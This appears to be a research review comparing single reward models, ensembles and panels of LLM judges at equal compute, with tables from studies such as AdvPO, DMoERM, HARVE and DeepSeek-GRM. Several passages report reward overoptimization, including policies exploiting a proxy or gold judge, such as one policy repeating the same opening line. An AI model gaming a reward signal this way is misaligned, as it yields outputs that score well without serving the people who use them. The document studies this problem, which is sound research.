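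Finding the best member also takes compute. In best-of-n, all five models can score the same pool of responses, so a trial takes as much scoring as the ensemble would. People then compare the responses that each model scored highest. Distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split takes roughly 800 judgements at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. After that the developer runs only one model, so the trial is worth the effort for a system that will sample heavily for months.

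In PPO, finding the best of five reward models takes much more compute than using all five as an ensemble. Testing them individually means training five policies, which multiplies the compute by five. Scoring one run with all five adds only 14% to 40% to that run's compute when all the models are the same size.

### Regularizing a single model

Ramé and colleagues trained the output layer first so that it wouldn't distort the network's pretrained features. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, address the same problem by keeping the original next-token output layer and training it alongside the reward head:

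loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text loss

The text loss is −log σ(β log π(y⁺|x)), which is high when the network gives the preferred response y⁺ a low probability. With α at 0.01 or less, this loss constrains the network only lightly. Scoring doesn't use the extra output layer, so it takes the same compute as scoring with an ordinary reward model.

The team motivates the text loss with an adversarial objective, which is to find a reward model that fits the comparisons while limiting how much the best possible policy can gain after a KL penalty. That policy is known to be proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β), and substituting it turns the adversarial part into a term that raises the probability of preferred responses. This step requires the preferred responses to have an average reward of zero. The final method also replaces the ideal policy with an output layer that doesn't have to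 match it, so the derivation doesn't guarantee any robustness.

The comparison ensemble averaged three ordinary models that differed only in seed. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench. The regularized models have either a small nonlinear reward head (the default) or a linear one.

| Base model and number of comparisons | One ordinary | Three averaged | One regularized, default head | One regularized, linear head |
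|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.5% | 65.2% | 66.8% | **69.5%** |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2% | 71.0% | 70.8% | **71.5%** |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.2% | 69.3% | **78.4%** | 78.3% |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3% | 76.6% | 77.6% | **79.5%** |

With Mistral and 40,000 comparisons, one regularized model beat the ensemble by 9 points at a third of the scoring compute. The other gaps are smaller, and the default version lost narrowly in one row. The team tested four versions of its method on this benchmark but only one ensemble. Their results varied a lot. With Gemma and 40,000 comparisons, the version with a linear head and a different text loss reached 61.7%, below the ordinary model.

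The same table contains a nearly compute-matched comparison that the paper doesn't discuss. Training on 40,000 comparisons took about 30 GPU-hours for a 2B Gemma model and 94 for a 7B Mistral model, so training three Gemma models takes about as much compute as training one Mistral model. Scoring compute is also similar. The single ordinary Mistral model's accuracy was higher than that of the three Gemma models by 3.0 points with the smaller dataset and 5.3 with the larger. Different companies pretrained the two base models, and accuracy doesn't directly measure policy quality, but the result agrees with the advantage of larger single models in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

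Yang and colleagues also optimized a Gemma 2B policy against reward models trained on 20,000 comparisons with gold labels. In best-of-n sampling up to n = 405, the policy reached a gold score of about 1.5 with the regularized Mistral reward model and 0.5 with the ordinary one. In PPO, the gold score kept rising with the regularized model but soon fell with the other methods. Taking the ensemble's minimum helped in some cases, but less than regularization did.

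Stronger ensembles were available. This one had three members, while Coste and colleagues found that four members worked noticeably better. The members were LoRA models that differed only in their seeds, which Zhai and colleagues found gave too little diversity. The scoring rules were the mean and the minimum, without a variance penalty. PPO also ran with no KL penalty, and in the earlier experiments even conservative ensembles overoptimized without one.

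The gold model may also have biased the results toward regularization. It is a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, like the larger proxies. A method that preserves a base model's features could match the scores of a gold model built from the same base more closely, whether or not it matches human preferences better. Regularization also did best with Gemma proxies, which have a different base from the gold model, but its lead was larger with Mistral proxies.

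### Uncertainty from the last layer

A single model can also provide the uncertainty estimate that an ensemble gets from disagreement. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use nearly the same formula as the Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ*:

u = b√(zᵀM⁻¹z)

The matrix M is built from the vectors z of individual training responses instead of the differences within pairs. The size of the penalty is set by b. For a vector of 4,096 entries, the calculation takes about 34 million operations per response, compared with about 7 trillion for a 7B model to process 500 tokens.

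The team's full method, AdvPO, compares the policy's average vector with the average vector of a set of reference responses, such as good human answers, instead of penalizing each response separately. If g is the difference between the two average vectors, AdvPO maximizes the policy's lead in average reward over the reference responses minus b√(gᵀM⁻¹g), along with the usual KL penalty. Uncertainties in opposite directions can cancel in the average, so this is less pessimistic than summing a penalty for each response.

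The team compared one Llama 7B reward model with a similarly sized ensemble of three OpenLLaMA 3B models. The ensemble had about 9 billion parameters in total, so scoring with it took somewhat more compute. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and three people voted whenever its verdicts conflicted or it judged the pair a tie. The table shows the percentage of wins, ties and losses for the first option in each row, on 200 assistant prompts from Anthropic's HH dataset and 100 Reddit posts.

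| Comparison | HH | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One 7B with a penalty per response, against three 3B | 39.5 / 29.5 / 31.0 | 64 / 8 / 26 |
| AdvPO, against three 3B | 43.0 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| AdvPO, against plain PPO with one 7B | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO, against PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| AdvPO, against five LoRA adapters | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19.0 | 84 / 0 / 16 |

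The first row is the cleanest comparison because both options penalize each response by its own uncertainty. The 7B model clearly won on summaries. On HH, it won on 79 prompts and lost on 62, which could easily be chance.

Plain PPO with one 7B model also seems to have done about as well as the ensemble. AdvPO beat each by 57 points on summaries, and on HH it beat plain PPO by 11.0 points and the ensemble by 12.5. The team doesn't report a direct comparison of the two. If they did equally well, a larger model with no uncertainty estimate would have matched three smaller ones that took more compute. However, the base models differ, and the 3B models may have been weaker for their size.

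AdvPO's lead comes partly from its access to reference responses. Giving plain PPO the same responses cut AdvPO's margin on summaries from 57 points to 16. The team also chose checkpoints differently for the two methods. For plain PPO, it kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts, which is a poor rule when overoptimization raises the reward and lowers the quality. For AdvPO, it avoided checkpoints where uncertainty kept rising. Some of AdvPO's advantage may therefore come from better checkpoint selection.

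### Experts for different qualities

Another way to improve on an ensemble is to specialize its members. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) sends each prompt to one of five groups of LoRA adapters, based on the type of task. Each of the five or six adapters in a group learns one quality, such as empathy in role-play or logic in written text, and a small network combines their outputs into a score. Ernie Bot, a commercial language model, supplied the preference labels for each quality.

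Training one group took about 80 GPU-hours, eight times as many as an ordinary reward model takes, and the labels cost about $3,000. Scoring takes about as much compute as it does with the five-adapter ensembles that Quan used for comparison.

The table shows how often each method agreed with human preferences. The ensemble column gives the best of the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty.

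| Backbone | Single model | Five-adapter ensemble | DMoERM | Without routing by task | Without routing, equal number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B | 58.2% | 62.6% | 70.7% | 67.0% | 64.1% |
| 7B | 59.2% | 63.6% | 72.1% | 68.4% | 65.3% |
| 14B | 60.5% | 65.1% | 73.2% | 69.6% | 66.5% |

The last column uses a sixth of the comparisons, because each comparison needs five extra labels. When the total number of labels is equal, the lead over the ensemble falls from about 4.5 points to about 1.5. Quan points out that this count is harsh on the method, since the extra labels slowed people down by only about 10%.

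In the first two columns, five adapters on the 1.8B backbone beat both the single 7B model and the single 14B model, using about as much scoring compute as one 9B model. This result favours ensembles over larger models and, taken at face value, contradicts the comparisons by Eisenstein and colleagues and those in the last two studies.

The single models may have been too weak to support that conclusion. Quan suggests the larger ones were not trained enough on the fixed dataset. The 14B model scored 60.5%, barely above GPT-4 with no examples (59.5%), while two human annotators agreed 74% of the time. Averaging also raised accuracy by more than 4 points here, compared with about 1 point on Yang and colleagues' familiar test data. All of the single model's weights appear to have been fine-tuned, while the ensemble's members used LoRA, so the fine-tuning method may explain some of the difference.

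Quan also tested the methods on role-play, using PPO and best-of-n with n up to 60,000. Beyond n = 8,000, the ensembles overoptimized to varying degrees and DMoERM did not. At the end of optimization, people preferred DMoERM's answers to the ensembles' about 87% of the time with best-of-n and 68% with PPO. Every method used the same KL penalty in PPO, 0.1. That is ten times the value at which the conservative ensembles of Coste and colleagues did best, though penalties aren't exactly comparable between reward models with different score scales.

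### Correcting known errors

More recent work targets errors that an ensemble's members would probably share. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, collected 1,203 pairs of responses in which the worse one has a specific attractive flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat. They tested eight public reward models with 0.6B to 20B parameters, and the larger models were not always more robust. A 3B Skywork model chose the better response in 82.8% of pairs, compared with 79.9% for a 20B InternLM2 model. When the flaw was a missing caveat, a regularized 3B model from the GRM series, which uses Yang and colleagues' method, chose the better response only 21% of the time.

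*HARVE* then corrects a reward model without retraining it. For each type of flaw, the team takes training pairs that fooled the model and averages the change in z from the good response to the flawed one. If P projects onto the directions found in this way, the reward head's weights w become

w − αPw

With α = 1, the score no longer depends on those directions. The team used separate development data to choose α values between 1.1 and 2.5. These values partly reverse the model's preference along those directions. Scoring takes no extra compute.

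The edit raised average accuracy on the targeted flaws across the eight models from 62% to 86%, compared with 70% after the better of two kinds of fine-tuning. Accuracy on other flaws hardly changed. These tests used fixed pairs of responses, and a heavily optimized policy may find flaws that nobody has catalogued. But the edit removes errors that averaging cannot, because it uses outside evidence about which response is better.

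### What a fair test needs

A developer could also regularize or edit every member of an ensemble. If an improved single model beats an ordinary ensemble, that shows the improvement is worth having, but not that one model is a better use of compute than several. Showing that would require the same improvements and compute budget for each option, as well as five other controls.

- **Equal tuning.** Each option gets the same number of trials for its KL penalty and other settings, and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint. The rule can't use the gold score, because a developer wouldn't have it.
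- **Several seeds.** In Coste and colleagues' PPO runs, win rates varied by about 3 points between reward models. If whole options vary as much, reliably detecting a 3-point difference takes about 17 runs of each, and each run of a five-member ensemble needs five new reward models.
- **The same data.** This includes labels from other models and reference responses.
- **An unrelated judge.** The gold model should come from a different pretrained model than any of the proxies, or people should do the judging.
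- **Equal optimization pressure.** Best-of-n should use the same n. For PPO, the comparison should cover the whole curve of quality against KL distance.

| Study | Tuning | Seeds | Data | Judge | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Best penalty for each, chosen by gold score | Five reward models, three PPO seeds | Same | Different model family | Equal in best-of-n |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Same penalties for each | 25 reward models per size | Same | Same family, with a PaLM 2 check at one size | Equal in best-of-n |
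| Yang and colleagues | More versions of the new method | One result per method | Same | Same base as the 7B proxies | Equal in best-of-n |
| Zhang, Ton and colleagues | Different checkpoint rules | One result per method | References for AdvPO | GPT-4 and people | Same penalty |
| Quan | One penalty for all | Three PPO seeds | Extra labels, except in one test | Different model family | Equal in best-of-n |

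None of these studies meets all five controls. Coste and colleagues come closest with their best-of-n results, which meet nearly all of them but don't include a larger single model at the ensemble's budget. Eisenstein and colleagues match the sizes more closely, but their judging has a weakness. Repeating their best-of-n tests with human judges would remove it without training any new policies.

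## Does the comparison change for reward models that write out judgements?

The reward models discussed so far read a response and output a number in one pass. A generative reward model writes a critique, then gives its score or verdict in the same text. Sampling produces a different critique each time, so a developer can also spend extra compute on several judgements from one model and combine them.

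### From a critique to a score

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, which DeepSeek built from Google's Gemma 2 27B. Given a prompt and one or more responses, the model writes principles for judging the responses, then a critique, then a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each response.

The team first fine-tuned the model on sampled judgements that gave the highest score to the response known to be better. They then trained it further with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for each judgement that scored that response highest and −1 for each that didn't.

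The team combines several judgements by adding up their scores. Suppose three judgements give response A scores of 7, 6 and 8, and response B scores of 7, 7 and 6. The totals are 21 and 20, so A wins even though the first judgement was a tie. Running an ordinary reward model several times gains nothing, because it gives the same text the same score every time.

### What repeated judgements cost

Writing a token takes about as much arithmetic as reading one. If a response and its prompt have T tokens and a judgement has G tokens, the operations for a model with N parameters are:

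- k judgements from one model: 2N(T + kG), if the model reads the response only once
- one judgement from each of k models: 2N × k(T + G)
- one judgement from a model k times as large: 2N × k(T + G)

If the response and each judgement are 500 tokens long, a 7B model that reads the response once and writes five judgements uses 42 trillion operations. A single judgement from a 21B model takes the same compute. Five 7B models writing one judgement each, or one 35B model writing a single judgement, would take 70 trillion. An ordinary 7B reward model, which writes no judgement, takes 7 trillion. DeepSeek-GRM loses most of the saving from reading once because it shuffles the responses before each judgement to avoid favouring one position.

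Writing out judgements can add more compute to PPO than an ordinary ensemble does. In the earlier count for models of equal size, five ordinary reward models raised a run's total from 20N to 28N operations per token. Five judgements as long as the response raise it to 30N, and 32 such judgements to 84N. Running time could rise even more, because a model writes its tokens one after another. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this inefficiency hinders large-scale use in reinforcement learning, although they expect about eight judgements in parallel to add little delay.

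### Can repeated sampling replace a larger model?

The DeepSeek team also trained larger generative reward models and tested them on RewardBench. The larger ones are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (about 21 billion of 236 billion, and 37 billion of 671 billion). The last column gives a rough measure of compute, the parameters used per token multiplied by the number of judgements. It assumes that judgements are equally long and that the model rereads the responses for each one.

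| Model | Training | Judgements | Accuracy | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | Both stages | 1 | 86.0% | 27 |
| 27B | Both stages | 8 | 87.7% | 216 |
| 27B | Both stages | 32 | 88.5% | 864 |
| 27B | First stage | 1 | 84.5% | 27 |
| 27B | First stage | 8 | 85.3% | 216 |
| 236B | First stage | 1 | 85.3% | 21 |
| 671B | First stage | 1 | 88.4% | 37 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that repeated sampling can do better than a larger model, since 32 judgements from the 27B model match one from the 671B model. But those 32 judgements took about 23 times as much arithmetic as the single one. The 27B model's advantage is that it needs less memory. At 2 bytes per parameter, its weights take 54 GB, compared with about 1,340 GB for the larger model.

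The training wasn't equal either. Because resources were limited, the team trained the larger models on only 50,000 examples and without reinforcement learning. When the 27B model had also completed only the first stage of training, it was 3.1 points behind the 671B model, even with eight judgements. Much of the 27B model's later success therefore came from better training rather than from voting.

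The gain from voting also depends on how the single judgement used for comparison was generated. Averaged over four benchmarks, one randomly sampled judgement scored 67.9%, and totalling 32 judgements scored 71.0%. But one judgement written with the most likely token at each step scored 69.9%, so a developer can get about two thirds of the improvement without extra sampling. Leaving out the written principles lowered that 69.9% to 67.5%, a bigger change than the 1.1 points gained by using 32 judgements instead.

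Filtering the judgements worked better than collecting more of them. The team trained an ordinary 27B reward model to predict whether a judgement was correct, then kept the half it rated highest. Eight judgements filtered this way scored 89.8% on RewardBench, higher than 32 unfiltered ones, and used roughly half the compute, including the filter. The filter had learned from labelled judgements, so it added information that more sampling could not provide.

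An ordinary reward model trained from the same base on compatible data still did better on some tasks. On pairs whose correct answer can be checked, such as mathematics and coding, it scored 66.7%, while 32 written judgements scored 60.4%. On a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, it scored 57.9%, while a single written judgement scored 69.0%. Writing a judgement therefore changes which errors a reward model makes, and the extra compute doesn't improve accuracy on every task.

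### Why voting leaves systematic errors

Repeated judgements differ only because of random sampling. They come from the same weights, so voting can't remove what the model has learned wrongly.

Suppose a model picks the better response 70% of the time on four fifths of pairs and 30% of the time on the rest, perhaps because the worse responses in those pairs are longer. The table shows how a majority vote affects accuracy if the samples for each pair are independent.

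| Judgements | Accuracy on most pairs | Accuracy on the misjudged fifth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | 70% |
| 15 | 95% | 5% | 77% |

Voting raises overall accuracy toward a limit of 80%, but makes the model more consistently wrong on the fifth of cases it misjudges. This would improve its benchmark score, but a policy trained against the vote would get a clearer reward for writing the kind of responses the model misjudges.

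Retraining the same model with a new seed adds a little variety. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two versions of a Qwen judge that differed only in their training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second version raised the effective size of their panel by only 0.11.

### Panels of different models

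A panel of judges from different companies is the written equivalent of an ensemble with separately pretrained members. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared a panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which was then the usual judge. The whole panel was seven to eight times cheaper than GPT-4 at the prices of the time. The first three columns below give agreement with human graders on question-answering datasets, corrected for chance. The last gives the correlation between each judge's ranking of language models and a public ranking based on people's votes.

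| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Haiku alone | 0.749 | 0.894 | **0.873** | 0.722 |
| Panel of three | **0.763** | **0.906** | 0.867 | **0.778** |

Both the panel and Haiku alone beat GPT-4 everywhere. On the question-answering tasks, most of the panel's advantage came from replacing an unsuitable judge, and pooling added little. GPT-4 was also sensitive to its instructions, and telling it not to overthink raised its agreement on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. Prices are only a loose guide to compute, and these models are now old.

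Later tests are less favourable to panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on three language-inference datasets with 100 human labels per item. The nine were statistically equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was 0.2 points more accurate than the best single judge on one dataset and 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate on the other two. On RewardBench, the panel scored 92.7% and the best judge 95.5%. This comparison somewhat favours the single judge, because the best judge was chosen using the correct labels. However, weighting the panel's votes by accuracy also used those labels and barely helped.

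Asking the nine judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike. On the first dataset, the average correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

Hossain and colleagues ran similar tests with newer models. The small models in the table below are five open-weight judges with at most 9 billion parameters each. The frontier models are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and the mixed panel combines all of these with three Gemini models. The figures are for 400 pairs from the second version of RewardBench.

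| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective size | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three frontier | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Eleven mixed | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The small models were far more independent and far less accurate. Their majority vote was more than 20 points below an average frontier judge, so their independence didn't make up for information they all lacked. Adding the small models and Gemini to the three frontier judges nearly tripled the panel's effective size but lowered its accuracy. On 300 pairs about safety, where the frontier judges were only slightly better than the others, the mixed panel was most accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0% for the three frontier judges.

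It is unclear how much using models from different companies diversifies a panel. In Kohli's tests, the average error correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Its 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, but the panel still beat every individual judge.

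The policy can share errors with the judge too. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family, because it marks a wrong answer correct when it would make the same mistake. Training a policy against a judge from its own family could reinforce the mistakes they share.

### Training a policy against written judgements

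All the results so far measure agreement with fixed labels. There is much less evidence about training a policy against written judgements, and two recent experiments suggest opposite conclusions.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 policies to write stories. At each step the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, a judge picked the better one, and DPO trained the policy on that choice. Some judges wrote out their reasoning. Others output only "A" or "B", which takes about as much compute as running an ordinary reward model on the same text. A 32B gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, labelled the judges' training data and rated the finished policies.

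The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size from 0.6B to 14B. But the answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. Across all eight, their policies' peak Elo was 126 points higher on average, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. Further training of a reasoning judge could also lead to a worse policy. In a separate test, a version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

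Increasing the judge's size helped more reliably. With a 4B policy, the peak rating was 1,488 with a 4B answer-only judge, 1,719 with a 14B answer-only judge and 1,507 with an 8B reasoning judge. The 8B judge would use as much compute as the 14B one if its reasoning were three quarters as long as the text it read. In that case, the larger judge was clearly the better use of compute here.

This result is uncertain because the gold judge was also an answer-only Qwen3 model and may have favoured judges like itself. A different Qwen3 judge preferred the answer-only policies' stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons. When the policy and judge were both 4B models, 94% of the answer-only policy's best-rated stories had the same opening line, which suggests that the policy had partly learned to exploit the gold judge.

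*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the reverse with 1.7B Qwen3 judges. Policies trained against either kind of judge eventually got very high rewards from that judge while their gold scores fell, but gold scores peaked higher and fell less with the reasoning judge. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, itself a reasoning model. In both experiments, the better-performing judges were the same kind as the gold judge, so the disagreement may reflect the choice of gold judge more than the value of reasoning.

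Neither experiment trained a policy on the combined verdict of several judgements or several models. Raychev and colleagues found that voting over 5 or 16 judgements modestly improved accuracy on fixed pairs, but to save compute they used one judgement per ordering of the two stories in training. Their set-up could be used to test training on combined judgements at equal compute. If the reasoning is about as long as the text being judged, six judgements from the 4B model require as much arithmetic as one from the 14B model.
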